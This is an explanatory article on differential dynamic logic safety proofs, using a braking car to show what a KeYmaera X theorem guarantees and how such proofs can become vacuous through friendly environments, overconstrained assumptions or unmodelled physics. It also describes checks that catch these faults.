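# What a differential dynamic logic safety proof guarantees about a deployed physical system

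## What a proved safety formula says

Differential dynamic logic (dL) is a formal logic for proving safety properties of computer-controlled machines. It models them as hybrid systems, in which a computer makes decisions at separate moments and physical quantities such as position and speed change continuously in between. The computer scientist André Platzer introduced the logic in 2007 and 2008, and the theorem prover KeYmaera X implements it. Its applications include railway systems, ground robots that avoid obstacles, and ACAS X, a collision avoidance system for aircraft (Platzer 2019, *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems*).

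A dL safety theorem is about a model. Platzer illustrates this with a verified model of a bouncing ball. If someone renames the file from bouncing-ball.kyx to car.kyx and reruns the proof, the theorem is still correct, but no car is safer as a result. What a theorem implies for a physical machine depends on how the model relates to that machine, and judging that relation requires reading the formula precisely.

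In this example, a car is at position x with speed v, and an obstacle is ahead of it at position m. The car accelerates at most at A, its brakes deliver a guaranteed deceleration B, and its controller makes a new decision at least once every T seconds.

### Hybrid programs

dL expresses models as hybrid programs. A program runs from one state to another, where a state assigns a real number to each variable. Mathematically, a program is the set of all pairs of start and end states that its runs connect. Six constructs are enough to write any hybrid program.

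| Construct | Effect | In the braking car |
|---|---|---|
| x := e | Sets x to the value of e, taking no time | a := −B applies the brakes |
| ?P | A test: continues unchanged if P is true, discards the run if P is false | Guards the decision to accelerate |
| x' = e & Q | Follows the differential equation for any length of time, including zero, while Q stays true | The car's motion between two decisions |
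| α; β | Runs α, then β | Decide, then move |
| α ∪ β | Runs either α or β | Accelerate or brake |
| α* | Repeats α any number of times, including zero | One control cycle after another |

The program does not specify which side of a ∪ runs, how often a loop repeats or how long a motion lasts. It also assigns no probabilities to these choices, so a proof must cover every possible combination of them. Unlike an if-statement, the test ?P has no alternative branch, and a run is excluded from consideration if P is false when it reaches the test. The domain constraint Q, written after the ampersand, applies the same restriction throughout a motion. The motion must stop before Q becomes false, and it cannot begin if Q is false at the start.

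With these pieces the car takes two lines, one for the controller and one for the plant, which is the part of the model that describes the physics:

```
ctrl  ≡ (?2B(m − x) ≥ v² + (A + B)(AT² + 2Tv); a := A) ∪ a := −B
plant ≡ t := 0; {x' = v, v' = a, t' = 1 & v ≥ 0 ∧ t ≤ T}
```

The controller may accelerate only if the inequality holds. It may brake at any time, so a controller that brakes exactly when the inequality fails is one special case. The plant resets a clock t and then lets the car move with constant acceleration a. The speed never drops below zero, because brakes do not push a car backwards, and the clock never passes T, so the controller runs again by then. Platzer (2012), in *Dynamic Logics of Dynamical Systems*, uses almost the same program, with a stoplight in place of the obstacle, and remarks that systems without a bound on reaction time are rarely safe.

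### Box and diamond formulas

To make claims about a program α, dL puts it in brackets in front of a condition P. The box formula [α]P is true in a given state if P holds after every run of α from that state. The diamond formula ⟨α⟩P is true if P holds after at least one run. Safety theorems nearly always have the shape

```
precondition → [(ctrl; plant)*] safety condition
```

which means that if the precondition holds at the start, then the safety condition holds in every state that any number of control cycles can reach. The shape is in current use. *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (2026), a study of the open-source driving software Autoware, models a vehicle that follows waypoints as a loop of control step and continuous motion in just this way. For the braking car the whole formula is

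```
v ≥ 0 ∧ A ≥ 0 ∧ B > 0 ∧ T > 0 ∧ v² ≤ 2B(m − x)  →  [(ctrl; plant)*] x ≤ m
```

The box formula covers every moment of the car's motion, even though it refers only to states "after every run." The plant may stop at any instant up to T and the loop may end after any cycle, so each of those moments is the end of some run.

A box formula on its own can be cheap. A car that never moves satisfies x ≤ m for ever, and a program with no runs at all satisfies every box formula, which logicians call vacuous truth. Platzer accordingly pairs the safety formula with a diamond formula: for every point p on the road there is a position of the stoplight for which the car is able to get as far as p. (A must be above zero for this, or a parked car would stay parked.)

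### The stopping distance and the controller's test

The inequality v² ≤ 2B(m − x) in the precondition requires the remaining distance, m − x, to be at least the car's stopping distance. A car that brakes at rate B from speed v takes v/B seconds to stop and covers v²/2B metres, and dividing the inequality by 2B gives v²/2B ≤ m − x. With v = 20 m/s and B = 5 m/s², the car takes 4 seconds and 40 metres to stop.

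Platzer proves that this condition is both necessary and sufficient for braking to keep the car short of m. The theorem does not cover a car that starts at 20 m/s with 39 metres of room, and no valid precondition could, because full braking carries that car a metre past the obstacle.

The test in front of a := A has to be stricter, because a controller that decides to accelerate may not get another turn for T seconds. Quesel, Mitsch and colleagues (2015), in *How to Model and Prove Hybrid Systems with KeYmaera*, derive it from the worst case, in which the car accelerates at A for the full cycle and only then brakes:

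- While accelerating, the car covers vT + AT²/2 and reaches the speed v + AT.
- Braking from that speed takes another (v + AT)²/2B.
- The sum must not exceed the room left, m − x.

Multiplying through by 2B and collecting terms turns the last line into 2B(m − x) ≥ v² + (A + B)(AT² + 2Tv), which is the test in the program. With the baseline values used from here on, v = 20 m/s, A = 2 m/s², B = 5 m/s² and T = 0.1 s, the car covers 2.01 m while accelerating, reaches 20.2 m/s and then needs 40.804 m to stop. The test therefore passes only if m − x is at least 42.814 m.

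So a possible reaction delay of one tenth of a second adds 2.814 m to the 40 m. This extra distance grows with speed, and at 40 m/s the same formula adds 5.614 m to the stopping distance. Quesel and colleagues warn against using a fixed safety margin because the theorem covers arbitrarily large values, and no constant margin is large enough for all of them.

### The loop invariant

The loop can repeat any number of times, so a proof cannot go through the cycles one at a time. *Differential Equation Inductive Robustness Axiomatization* (2026) describes the standard approach, which is to find a loop invariant J, a condition that is true after each cycle if it was true before. It is then enough to prove that the precondition implies J, that each pass through ctrl and plant preserves J, and that J implies the safety condition.

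The safety condition itself is usually a poor candidate. A car doing 20 m/s one metre from the obstacle satisfies x ≤ m, yet even if it brakes at once, it travels 1.975 m in the next tenth of a second and hits the obstacle. The stopping-distance condition, v² ≤ 2B(m − x), does work. It meets the first requirement because it is part of the precondition. It also implies x ≤ m, because v² is never negative and B is positive, so m − x cannot be negative.

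The proof still has to cover a single pass through the loop. A proof rule for the choice operator ∪ splits that pass into one case per decision, because a choice is safe exactly when both of its options are.

While the car brakes, v² changes at the rate 2v·(−B) = −2Bv, and 2B(m − x) changes at the same rate. The difference between them therefore stays constant, so if the inequality held at the start, it still holds whenever the motion stops.

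The car accelerates only if the test is true at the moment of decision. After t seconds, the invariant amounts to 2B(m − x) ≥ v² + (A + B)(At² + 2tv), where x and v are the values at the decision. This is the test with t in place of T. The right-hand side grows with t because A and v are not negative, so a test that allows for the full T seconds also covers every earlier moment. The invariant therefore holds whether the controller next runs after 0.03 s or after the full 0.1 s.

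Nothing in this argument uses the number 20 or the number 0.1. It works on the symbols.

### What the proof covers and testing cannot

A test drive that ends in a collision is good evidence that a design is unsafe. Platzer argues that collision-free test drives are only weak evidence that it is safe, because any finite set of tests on a system with infinitely many states leaves infinitely many situations untried. If the braking car makes ten decisions a second, it makes 100 decisions in ten seconds. With two options at each decision, there are up to 2¹⁰⁰ possible sequences, even without varying the speed or the durations.

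The theorem covers all of them because a valid dL formula is true in every state, and a state includes the values of A, B, T and m as well as x and v. One proof therefore holds for both a lorry with weak brakes and a sports car, provided the test uses the right values for each. When Quesel and colleagues removed the test from a version of their car model, KeYmaera, the predecessor of KeYmaera X, produced a counterexample in which the car starts 23 units short of the stop sign, with a speed of 986 and an acceleration of 38, and is 75.79 units past the sign 0.1 time units later. No car drives like that if the units are metres and seconds, but the counterexample still refutes the formula, which would have to be true for all positive values.

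The proof also covers every decision that the model permits. A controller that brakes at the first sight of an obstacle and one that accelerates whenever the test passes both choose between the same two options, so the theorem applies to both. In a later version of the model by Quesel and colleagues, the controller can pick any acceleration between −B and A once the test has passed, and the same inequality still keeps the car safe. *Formal Development of Safe Automated Driving using Differential Dynamic Logic* (2022) uses this freedom to make a safety proof independent of how engineers implement the ordinary driving controller.

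A proved safety formula also covers runs of any length. Numerical tools that compute reachable states can handle complicated physics, but they lose precision as the time horizon grows. *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games* (Kabra, Laurent et al., 2026) cites a 2025 competition benchmark on predator and prey populations where the goal was to cover 3.64 time units. The paper's own proof, for a modified version of the problem, covers unlimited time.

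Finding such proofs used to require an expert. Kabra and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5 propose proof steps and KeYmaera X check them, on five case studies that the prover's existing automation could not solve. When GPT-5 also had to summarise its failed attempts, the system proved all five, including one that had taken a human expert three days. Such proofs are therefore getting easier to produce, and people's remaining work is increasingly to choose the model of the physical system.

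### The condition for transfer to the machine

Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, give the condition under which a safety theorem carries over to a real system. Write γ for the real system, α* for the model, and ρ for the set of pairs of start and end states that belongs to each. The theorem transfers if

```
ρ(γ) ⊆ ρ(α*)
```

that is, if every state change the machine makes is one the model allows. The reasoning is short. A machine that starts in the precondition and makes only such changes has a history that is itself a run of the model, and the box formula holds for all runs of the model.

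The inclusion is required in only one direction, so the machine may do less than the model allows. A real controller may insist on twice the distance before it accelerates, or decide every 0.05 s instead of every 0.1 s, but it may not decide every 0.2 s. A system can also be safe and still fail this condition. A car standing still in front of the obstacle with its brakes on is safe, but it does not fit the two-line program above. Braking sets a = −B, which at v = 0 would make the speed negative at once. The domain constraint v ≥ 0 therefore permits only a motion of zero duration, and no run contains a car that brakes at a standstill for a tenth of a second. Quesel and colleagues avoid the problem with a third option, a := 0, which is available only when v = 0.

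A proof of the inclusion would need γ as a mathematical object, and nobody has a complete description of a physical car. People can analyse the source code of the controller's software, but there is "[n]o source code for physics", as Platzer says in his lecture *Verified Models & Verified Runtime Validation*.

Logicians can write a more detailed model, with tyre slip and the slope of the road, and prove that the simple model allows everything the detailed one does. This is often worth doing, but it establishes a relation between two models, and the detailed model's relation to the car is still unproved. Platzer rejects relying on further models because each needs its own justification. The transfer condition is an empirical claim that measurements can refute or support, and Mitsch and Platzer check it at runtime, one observed state change after another.

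### Where assumptions enter the formula

The transfer condition concerns the whole machine at once, so the table divides it by the part of the formula that contains each assumption. Platzer's lecture does this for the precondition, the controller, the plant and the safety condition. The table also separates constants, timing and arithmetic, which are easier to overlook.

| Part of the formula | What the theorem takes for granted | In the braking car |
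|---|---|---|
| Precondition | The machine is in such a state when the controller takes over | At 20 m/s, at least 40 m of room |
| Tests | The real controller makes the same check, on the true values | It accelerates at 20 m/s only with 42.814 m of room, and its readings of x and v are exact |
| Domain constraints | The physics never leaves the domain | The car does not roll backwards |
| Differential equations | The motion follows them exactly | Acceleration is constant between decisions, with no wind, slope or gradual build-up of brake pressure |
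| Constants | The numbers are right and stay right | The brakes deliver B = 5 m/s² on every road, and the obstacle stays at m |
| Timing | Decisions come at least every T seconds and take no time themselves | No cycle exceeds 0.1 s, and a := −B acts at once |
| Real arithmetic | Every quantity has infinite precision | The processor evaluates the test without rounding |
| Safety condition | It expresses what people mean by safe | x is the position of the front bumper and not of the satellite antenna |

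Some of these entries are hard to see in the notation. For example, the domain constraint v ≥ 0 ∧ t ≤ T contains two separate conditions. The braking system has to ensure that v ≥ 0, and the computer's scheduler has to ensure that t ≤ T. If either fails, no run of the model corresponds to what the car is doing, and the theorem guarantees nothing about it.

The dL axiom for tests makes [?Q]P equivalent to Q → P, so any condition in a test becomes an assumption in the rest of the proof. This is harmless when the controller enforces the condition, as it does with the distance check, but risky when the condition describes the environment. For example, if a modeller writes the test ?(the road is dry), the safety proof does not apply to wet roads.

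Other assumptions are not stated anywhere in the formula. Hybrid programs follow what Quesel and colleagues call the explicit change principle, under which a variable keeps its value unless the program changes it. Nothing in ctrl or plant changes m, so the obstacle cannot move. If the obstacle is a pedestrian walking towards the car, the theorem does not apply.

Exact arithmetic matters more here than its place near the bottom of the table suggests, because the baseline car has no slack. A car that passes the test with exactly 42.814 m remaining, accelerates for the full 0.1 s and then brakes comes to rest with its bumper at x = m. The safety condition x ≤ m holds with zero margin, so any rounding error in the wrong direction violates it. *Complete Robust Hybrid Systems Reachability* (Abou El Wafa and Platzer, 2026) restricts the syntax of dL so that infinitesimal perturbations cannot make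 a true specification false. A 10 cm position sensor error is not infinitesimal, so the braking car's test needs an explicit numerical margin to account for it.

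## Checking that the theorem is not true for an empty reason

The assumptions in a safety formula can be so strong that the model has no runs left, or no dangerous ones. The formula is then valid whatever the controller does. KeYmaera X can prove it correctly, but the proof provides no evidence about the controller.

Ordinary work on a proof increases the risk that the theorem is true for an empty reason. Fulton (2017) observes in *KeYmaera X*, a tutorial on the prover, that most early proof attempts fail because an obvious assumption is missing, such as the sign of a constant, the time limit t ≤ T or the condition v ≥ 0. Adding the assumption and trying again is usually right, but every added assumption makes the formula easier to prove, whether or not the assumption is true of the machine. Fulton advises looking for counterexamples. A counterexample is also one of the states that the new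 assumption will exclude, so the modeller can ask whether the real machine could be in that state.

### Four small changes to the braking car

Each of the following changes to the braking car leaves a valid safety formula.

A safety theorem with a contradictory precondition is true but guarantees nothing. The precondition here contains v² ≤ 2B(m − x), where B > 0. Suppose a modeller who measures positions in the wrong direction adds x > m. The right-hand side is then negative, but v² cannot be negative, so no state satisfies the precondition. The implication is therefore true in every state, and it would still be true if the safety condition were 0 = 1.

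A less obvious version adds the assumptions v = 20 and m − x = 30. These are consistent with the rest because B has no fixed value, and B = 7 makes 2B(m − x) equal to 420, which is more than v² = 400. For the baseline car, B = 5 and 2B(m − x) is only 300, so the theorem doesn't cover it, though it does cover some other cars.

**A test that discards the dangerous runs.** Delete the braking option from the controller:

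```
ctrl  ≡ ?2B(m − x) ≥ v² + (A + B)(AT² + 2Tv); a := A
```

The car in this model has no brakes, but the formula is still valid. A car at 20 m/s with 42.814 m of room passes the test once and speeds up to 20.2 m/s. It would then need 43.646 m to pass again but has only 40.804 m, so the test fails and the model's run ends before the car reaches the obstacle. A real car that continued at 20.2 m/s would hit the obstacle about two seconds later. The model breaks a rule given by Quesel and colleagues that a test should fail only where the original system could not take that branch either.

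**A domain constraint that contains the safety condition.** Add x ≤ m to the plant:

```
plant ≡ t := 0; {x' = v, v' = a, t' = 1 & v ≥ 0 ∧ t ≤ T ∧ x ≤ m}
```

If the domain constraint rules out positions past the obstacle, all motion in the model ends there, at any speed, and a controller that only ever accelerates is provably safe. In the lecture slides *Events & Responses*, Platzer makes this mistake on purpose with a ping-pong ball whose height x must stay at or below 5. A paddle can hit the ball back between heights 4 and 5, but the controller may run too late to hit it. The proof succeeds anyway if x ≤ 5 is in the domain constraint, because the model then excludes any motion above 5. Platzer comments that the "correctness statements only hold in that other universe".

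Domain constraints are legitimate when they describe the physics and do not already imply safety. *The Structure of Differential Invariants and Differential Cut Elimination* (2011) gives the example of an aircraft controller whose domain constraint is that air speed is not negative, which does not imply that two aircraft will avoid colliding. In *A Usage-Aware Sequent Calculus for Differential Dynamic Logic*, Dotzel, Mitsch and Platzer (2023) similarly consider a proof about a controller vacuous if safety already follows from the domain constraints.

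Platzer fixes this by letting the physics continue on the other side of the boundary. For the car, the plant becomes a choice between motion with x ≤ m and motion with x ≥ m. The model then allows the car to pass the obstacle, so the proof has to show that the controller prevents it. Both regions must include x = m. If the second were x > m, a car at the obstacle could not enter it, and the proof would be empty again.

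**Time that cannot advance.** Move the clock reset from the plant to the front of the loop:

```
precondition → [t := 0; (ctrl; {x' = v, v' = a, t' = 1 & v ≥ 0 ∧ t ≤ T})*] x ≤ m
```

The clock now limits the whole drive instead of a single cycle. However many times the loop repeats, the car moves for at most 0.1 s in total, about two metres at 20 m/s, and the theorem covers nothing after that.

The original two-line program has a small fault of the same kind. A stationary car cannot keep braking, and it may accelerate only if it has at least 1.4 cm of room, so a car that has stopped closer than that has no option that lets time pass. This fault is easy to overlook, but it does not undermine the safety claim because the car is standing still.

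### The exploiting controller

These changes are easy to spot because someone made them on purpose. Selvaraj, Krook and colleagues (2022), in *On How to Not Prove Faulty Controllers Safe in Differential Dynamic Logic*, describe two modelling errors that are much harder to see, using a safety controller for automated driving. Selvaraj, Krook and colleagues (2024), in *On proving that an unsafe controller is not proven safe*, extend the analysis. In both papers the loop has four parts:

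- env chooses the position of the obstacle, as reported by the car's perception software.
- aux is the ordinary driving software, which requests an acceleration. The model treats it as a black box.
- ctrl is the safety controller, which passes the request on or overrides it.
- plant is the same motion as in the braking car.

In the letters used so far, with S for an emergency braking rate stronger than B, the first faulty model is

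```
env   ≡ m := *; ?(m − x ≥ v²/2B)
aux   ≡ a := *; ?(−B ≤ a ≤ A)
ctrl  ≡ if ¬(m − x ≥ vT + AT²/2) then a := −S
```

The notation m := * gives m an arbitrary value, and the test after it keeps only the values that meet the condition. The condition in env requires enough room for the car to stop. This looks reasonable, because no controller could be safe if an obstacle could appear right in front of a moving car.

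The fault is in ctrl. It checks that the car will not pass the obstacle during the next cycle, but it does not check that the car can still stop afterwards.

Selvaraj and colleagues give an example with T = 1 s, A = 2 m/s² and B = 3 m/s². The car stands at x = 0, the obstacle is at 1 m, and the driving software requests 1.8 m/s². Even at full acceleration the car would cover only 1 m in the cycle, so ctrl accepts the request. One second later the car is at 0.9 m and moving at 1.8 m/s. It needs 1.8²/(2 × 3) = 0.54 m to stop, but the obstacle is only 0.1 m away. (The papers print a speed of 2 m/s in this comparison, which does not affect the conclusion.) Stopping in 0.1 m would take a deceleration of 16.2 m/s², far more than ordinary road tyres can deliver.

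At this point the model should contain a collision, but env runs first in the next cycle. Its test requires m − x ≥ 0.54, so the obstacle must be at 1.44 m or beyond. The run in which the obstacle stays at 1 m fails the test and is excluded from the model, so in every remaining run the obstacle has jumped forward at least 44 cm.

KeYmaera X proves this model safe with the loop invariant x ≤ m. At the start of a cycle, the proof assumes only that the car has not passed the obstacle. The test in env then adds the assumption that the car has room to stop. If ctrl accepts the request, the car stays short of m for one cycle. If ctrl overrides it, the car brakes harder than B and also stays short. Either way, x ≤ m holds at the end of the cycle, and the next env test again assumes room to stop, so the controller never has to preserve that room.

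Selvaraj and colleagues call this an exploiting controller, and they call an environment "friendly" if it discards such inconvenient behaviour. The problem also exists outside dL. In reactive synthesis, software constructs a controller from a specification of the form "if the environment meets its assumptions, the controller meets its guarantees". A controller can satisfy that specification by steering into a state where the environment cannot meet its assumptions.

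Runtime monitoring does not keep the car safe either. A monitor would detect at 0.9 m that the obstacle had not moved as the model requires and would switch to a fallback, but Selvaraj and colleagues point out that the unsafe decision has already happened by then.

### A condition that rules out exploitation

The remedy starts by specifying which environment changes the model must always permit. Selvaraj and colleagues write these as a relation R between the old and new environment values. In the driving example, R is m ≤ m⁺, where m and m⁺ are the obstacle's current and next positions, so the model must always allow the obstacle to stay where it is or move further away.

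Write s for the physical state, e for the environment's value and J for the loop invariant. The theorem uses two formulas:

```
γ  ≡  ∀s ∀e ( J(s,e) → [env; aux; ctrl; plant] J(s,e) )
ρ  ≡  ∀s ∀e ∀e₁ ( J(s,e) ∧ R(e,e₁) → ⟨env⟩ e = e₁ )
```

The formula γ is the usual induction step: one pass through the loop preserves the invariant. The formula ρ requires that, from every state in the invariant, env has a run that produces each value that R lists. If both are valid, then so is

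```
∀s ∀e₀ ∀e ( J(s,e₀) ∧ R(e₀,e) → [aux; ctrl; plant] J(s,e) )
```

The controller preserves the invariant for every environment change in R, without relying on env to exclude any of them. By ρ, for any state in the invariant and any new value listed in R, some run of env produces that value. By γ, every run of the loop preserves the invariant, including the runs that begin with that run of env.

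If R contains only "stay the same", ρ reduces to the condition that the loop invariant implies the test in env. The invariant x ≤ m does not meet this condition, because a car at 0.9 m moving at 1.8 m/s satisfies x ≤ m but violates the test. The stopping-distance condition v² ≤ 2B(m − x) does, because it is the same inequality as the test. But with that invariant, γ is false for the faulty controller, which drives the car from a state with enough room to stop into one without it.

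The 2024 paper adds a quicker fix for many models, which is to replace env with env ∪ ?true. The added branch does nothing and is always available, so the obstacle can stay where it is in every state. The example above then becomes a genuine counterexample. Selvaraj and colleagues show that adding this branch does not break the induction step when R includes "stay the same" and both γ and ρ are valid. R remains more general, because some models have to permit something other than "stay the same".

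### The unchallenged controller

The second error leaves env and the faulty ctrl as they were and adds a requirement on the driving software:

```
(v + aT ≥ 0 → vT + aT²/2 ≤ v²/2B)  ∧  (v + aT < 0 → a ≤ −B)
```

The first half allows only requests under which the car travels no more than its stopping distance in one cycle. The second half deals with requests that would stop the car within the cycle. Since env already guarantees that the stopping distance is clear, the two assumptions together keep the car short of the obstacle for one cycle, with or without a safety controller. Even so, the assumption about requests could look like a reasonable design requirement.

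For example, a car at 6 m/s with T = 1 s and B = 3 m/s² has a stopping distance of 6 m. A request of a = 0 meets the requirement and moves the car exactly 6 m in that 1 s, so the car may reach the obstacle at full speed. The condition x ≤ m holds at that moment, and in the next cycle env has to put the obstacle at least 6 m further on. The proof closes even if ctrl is deleted from the model.

The initial condition makes the theorem weaker still, although the papers do not mention this. The car starts at rest, and at v = 0 the requirement allows only two requests, a = 0 and a = −B. Neither moves a stationary car, so the car in the model never leaves its starting position.

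A common safeguard against vacuous proofs is to prove that at least one good run exists:

```
precondition → ⟨env; aux; ctrl; plant⟩ safety condition
```

This check detects assumptions that contradict each other, because they leave the model with no runs. It cannot detect that the controller is never challenged in the over-constrained model. That model has many runs, all of them safe, but none in which the car would crash without the controller, and the formula requires only one good run.

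Selvaraj and colleagues therefore ask whether the invariant survives when ctrl is gone:

```
χ  ≡  ∀s ∀e ∀a ( J → [env; aux; plant] J )
```

If χ is valid, the proof has not verified the controller. The negation, ¬χ, is true when the environment, the driving software and the physics can together break the invariant from some state that satisfies it. In that case, Selvaraj and colleagues call the controller "challenged".

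Proving ¬χ directly can be hard in a large model, and a failed attempt does not show which part is at fault. Their second theorem splits the question. It uses a version of the invariant that also depends on the requested acceleration. In the driving example, J(s,e,a) means that the car can hold acceleration a for one cycle and still stop in time. For a = −B this is the ordinary stopping-distance condition, and a₁ stands for a fixed value such as −B. If

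```
ψ  ≡  ∃s ∃e ∃a₁ ( J(s,e,a₁) ∧ ⟨env; aux⟩( ¬J(s,e,a) ∧ ⟨plant⟩ ¬J(s,e,a₁) ) )
```

is valid, then the controller is challenged in some run. In words, there is a safe state from which the driving software can request something dangerous, and the physics does not undo the danger by itself. If the physics always did, the controller would again have nothing to do.

### What stays provable

Selvaraj and colleagues tried these conditions on the two faulty models and on a corrected one. The corrected controller accepts a request only if the braking car's test passes. In the example with the obstacle at 1 m, that test requires 1.67 m, so the controller brakes.

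| Model | Loop invariant | Extra condition | Provable | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting | x ≤ m | none | Yes | The controller exploits env |
| Exploiting | x ≤ m | ρ | No | The invariant is too weak |
| Exploiting | v² ≤ 2B(m − x) | ρ | No | The controller does not meet the requirement |
| Unchallenged | x ≤ m | none | Yes | The controller is unchallenged |
| Unchallenged | x ≤ m | ¬χ | No | The invariant holds without the controller |
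| Corrected | x ≤ m | none | Yes | |
| Corrected | x ≤ m | ρ and ¬χ | No | The invariant is too weak |
| Corrected | v² ≤ 2B(m − x) | ρ and ¬χ | Yes | |

Without the extra conditions, KeYmaera X proves all three models with the same invariant, so the results don't show which controller is correct and which are faulty.

The corrected model also fails when the invariant is only x ≤ m, so a failed condition does not by itself mean the controller is faulty. To find out whether it is, one can strengthen the invariant and check again. The corrected model then passes, but the exploiting model still fails because of its controller.

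The table has no row for the unchallenged model with the stronger invariant, but the faulty controller can break the invariant in that case. For example, at 6 m/s with 7 m of room and A = 2 m/s², the controller accepts a request of a = 0, and one second later the car has 1 m left and needs 6 m.

Selvaraj and colleagues applied both conditions to a model of the European Train Control System that Platzer and Jan-David Quesel had verified in 2009. KeYmaera X proved both, so that model has neither error. This is probably because Platzer and Quesel had derived its invariant by asking which states a train can still be controlled from.

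### An order for the checks

The following checks take little work compared with the safety proof. Their order matters because an implication with a contradictory premise is valid even when its conclusion is a diamond formula, so passing the second check is uninformative unless the model has passed the first.

1. **Find concrete numbers that satisfy the precondition.** Use the machine's own constants. For the braking car, v = 20, A = 2, B = 5, T = 0.1 and m − x = 50 will do, since 400 ≤ 500. It is worth adding a state on the edge of the precondition, here m − x = 40, because a precondition that admits only parked cars also has solutions. This check covers the starting state only, and every later test or domain constraint could still block the model.

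2. **Prove that runs exist and that time passes.** Add a second clock c to the plant, with c' = 1, and never reset it. Then prove

   ```
   J ∧ c = 0 → ⟨(ctrl; plant)*⟩ c ≥ 1
   ```

   where J includes the sign conditions on v and the constants. Starting from J rather than from the precondition matters. Every run preserves J, so if one more second is always possible, there is no limit to the total. The car without brakes fails this check, and so does the car with the misplaced clock reset. The model's own clock t would be a poor choice here, because in the second of these models t can sit at T for ever.

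The original two-line program also fails this check when the car is at rest against the obstacle. Adding the third option from Quesel and colleagues, a := 0 at standstill, fixes this. Since a parked car passes the check, Platzer's formula that the car can reach any point on the road should accompany this one. The check misses both errors that Selvaraj and colleagues describe, because a diamond formula needs only one run, and env can put the obstacle far away in that run.

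3. **Delete the controller and try the proof again.** Replace ctrl by a := *; ?(−B ≤ a ≤ A), which permits any acceleration within the car's limits. The safety formula should now be false. A failed proof attempt is weak evidence of that, because the prover may only have run out of time, so it is better to exhibit a crash. A braking car that starts at 20 m/s with 40 m of room and keeps accelerating passes the obstacle after 1.83 s.

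Another useful check is to also try the safety condition itself as the loop invariant. With x ≤ m in the domain constraint, that proof closes immediately and reveals the fault, while the stopping-distance invariant would fail and make the controller look necessary.

The exploiting controller passes this check, since the car in that model does crash without it. A controller with one branch that matters and another that the proof never uses also passes. Dotzel and colleagues designed a proof calculus to find such unused parts. It follows each elementary condition and assignment through a finished proof and marks it as needed unchanged, open to generalisation, or removable. In one example, a skydiver may stay in free fall only above 100 m, among other conditions, but the proof never uses the height condition. They prove that the changes the calculus marks preserve validity, but their 2023 paper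 leaves part of the implementation to later work.

4. **Check that the loop invariant implies the environment assumptions.** This is ρ, or its simpler form when the environment only has to be able to stay the same. If it fails, a stronger invariant is needed before the proof counts. Control engineering offers a place to look for one: the maximal control invariant set, which is the largest set of states from which some permitted control keeps the system inside the set. Selvaraj and colleagues show that for their car it is exactly v² ≤ 2B(m − x), and they cite closed-form expressions for some more complicated systems. The set depends on the physics and the control limits alone, so one still has to prove that the actual controller stays inside it.

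R. Selvaraj and colleagues' relation lets the obstacle stay where it is or move away, so passing the check gives no assurance about an obstacle that approaches. The check also covers only env, so it does not apply to the two-line braking car, which has no env because its obstacle is fixed by default.

5. **Plant a known fault.** Weaken the braking car's test to m − x ≥ vT + AT²/2, the faulty check from the exploiting model. At 20 m/s it asks for 2.01 m of room where the correct test asks for 42.814 m. The proof should fail and a counterexample should exist. If the proof still closes, an assumption somewhere is doing the controller's work.

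In the exploiting model, removing the controller altogether breaks the proof, but the subtler fault does not. A good planted fault is therefore one that an engineer might make, such as leaving out the stopping distance or the reaction time. Trying every fault is rarely practical, because each one needs its own proof attempt and, as Dotzel and colleagues note, the computation needed for the arithmetic grows doubly exponentially with the number of variables.

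## Making the modelled physics include the real physics

A model can pass all of these checks and still not match any real car. The two-line car brakes at exactly 5 m/s² as soon as the controller commands it, the road is level, and the tyres never slip. Every model of a physical machine contains such simplifications, called idealizations, but only some of them are dangerous.

### Which idealizations do harm

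An idealization is harmless under the transfer condition if the model still allows everything the real system does. Such a model is an over-approximation of the system. Any extra motions it allows make the theorem harder to prove, but the theorem, once proved, still holds for the car.

Brakes that are weaker than the model assumes violate this condition. Suppose slipping tyres reduce the deceleration to 4 m/s² while the controller's test still uses B = 5. At 20 m/s with 42.814 m of room, the test passes. The car accelerates for 0.1 s, which takes it 2.01 m closer and up to 20.2 m/s, and then brakes over the remaining 40.804 m. Its speed at the obstacle follows from

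```
v² = 20.2² − 2 · 4 · 40.804 ≈ 81.6
```

so it hits the obstacle at about 9 m/s, or 33 km/h. Stopping from 20.2 m/s at 4 m/s² takes 51.005 m, and the test should have demanded 2.01 + 51.005 = 53.015 m.

The theorem itself is still true, and the fault is a wrong number in the controller. Other departures from the model have similar effects on a car that starts in the same position:

| What the real car does | Result | Room the car needed |
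|---|---|---|
| Brakes at 4 m/s² | Hits the obstacle at 9.0 m/s | 53.0 m |
| Drives down a 5% slope, which adds 0.49 m/s² forwards | Hits it at 6.5 m/s | 47.5 m |
| Builds up brake force evenly over 0.3 s | Hits it at 5.5 m/s | 45.8 m |
| Gains 0.3 m/s² of deceleration from air drag while braking | Stops 2.3 m short | 40.5 m |

The two-line model's plant sets the deceleration to exactly 5 m/s², which excludes a car that drag slows at 5.3 m/s² as well as one that slows at only 4 m/s². Leaving out drag is harmless because drag only shortens the stop, but extending the theorem to a car with drag takes an additional argument that stronger braking never carries a car further forward. With a plant that allows a range of decelerations, this argument becomes part of the proof.

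### Four ways to widen the plant

| Modelling choice | In the braking car | What it covers | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic constants | B stays a letter, with B > 0 | Any car whose brakes have a fixed, known strength | Harder arithmetic, and someone must supply a true value |
| Arbitrary values within bounds | a := *; ?(a ≤ −B) replaces a := −B | Brakes of at least strength B, with a new value each cycle | The controller plans for the weakest case |
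| Differential inequality | a − l ≤ v' ≤ a + u replaces v' = a | A push that varies from moment to moment, such as wind | The controller gives up u of its braking, and the equation has no single solution |
| Richer equations | v' depends on position, speed and brake pressure | Effects that engineers understand in detail | Long proofs, and more quantities to measure |

The first choice is already in the braking-car theorem. If engineers know only that the brakes deliver a deceleration of between 4 and 6 m/s², the controller has to use 4.

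With the second choice, the theorem also covers the stronger brakes. The proof hardly changes, except that while the car brakes, v² now falls at least as fast as 2B(m − x) rather than at the same rate. Platzer recommends this deliberate imprecision for unpredictable environments and for control decisions whose details do not matter to safety. However, the test ?(a ≤ −B) is still an assumption about the brakes. The model also keeps each value of a fixed until the next decision, so it does not cover a gust of wind in the middle of a cycle.

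### A bounded disturbance in the proof

Platzer and Quesel (2009), in *European Train Control System*, used the third choice to cover wind, friction and imperfect transmission of force from the engine. Their trains must not exceed a given speed at a given point. With that speed set to zero, their conditions apply directly to the braking car, whose plant becomes

```
t := 0; {x' = v, a − l ≤ v' ≤ a + u, t' = 1 & v ≥ 0 ∧ t ≤ T}
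```

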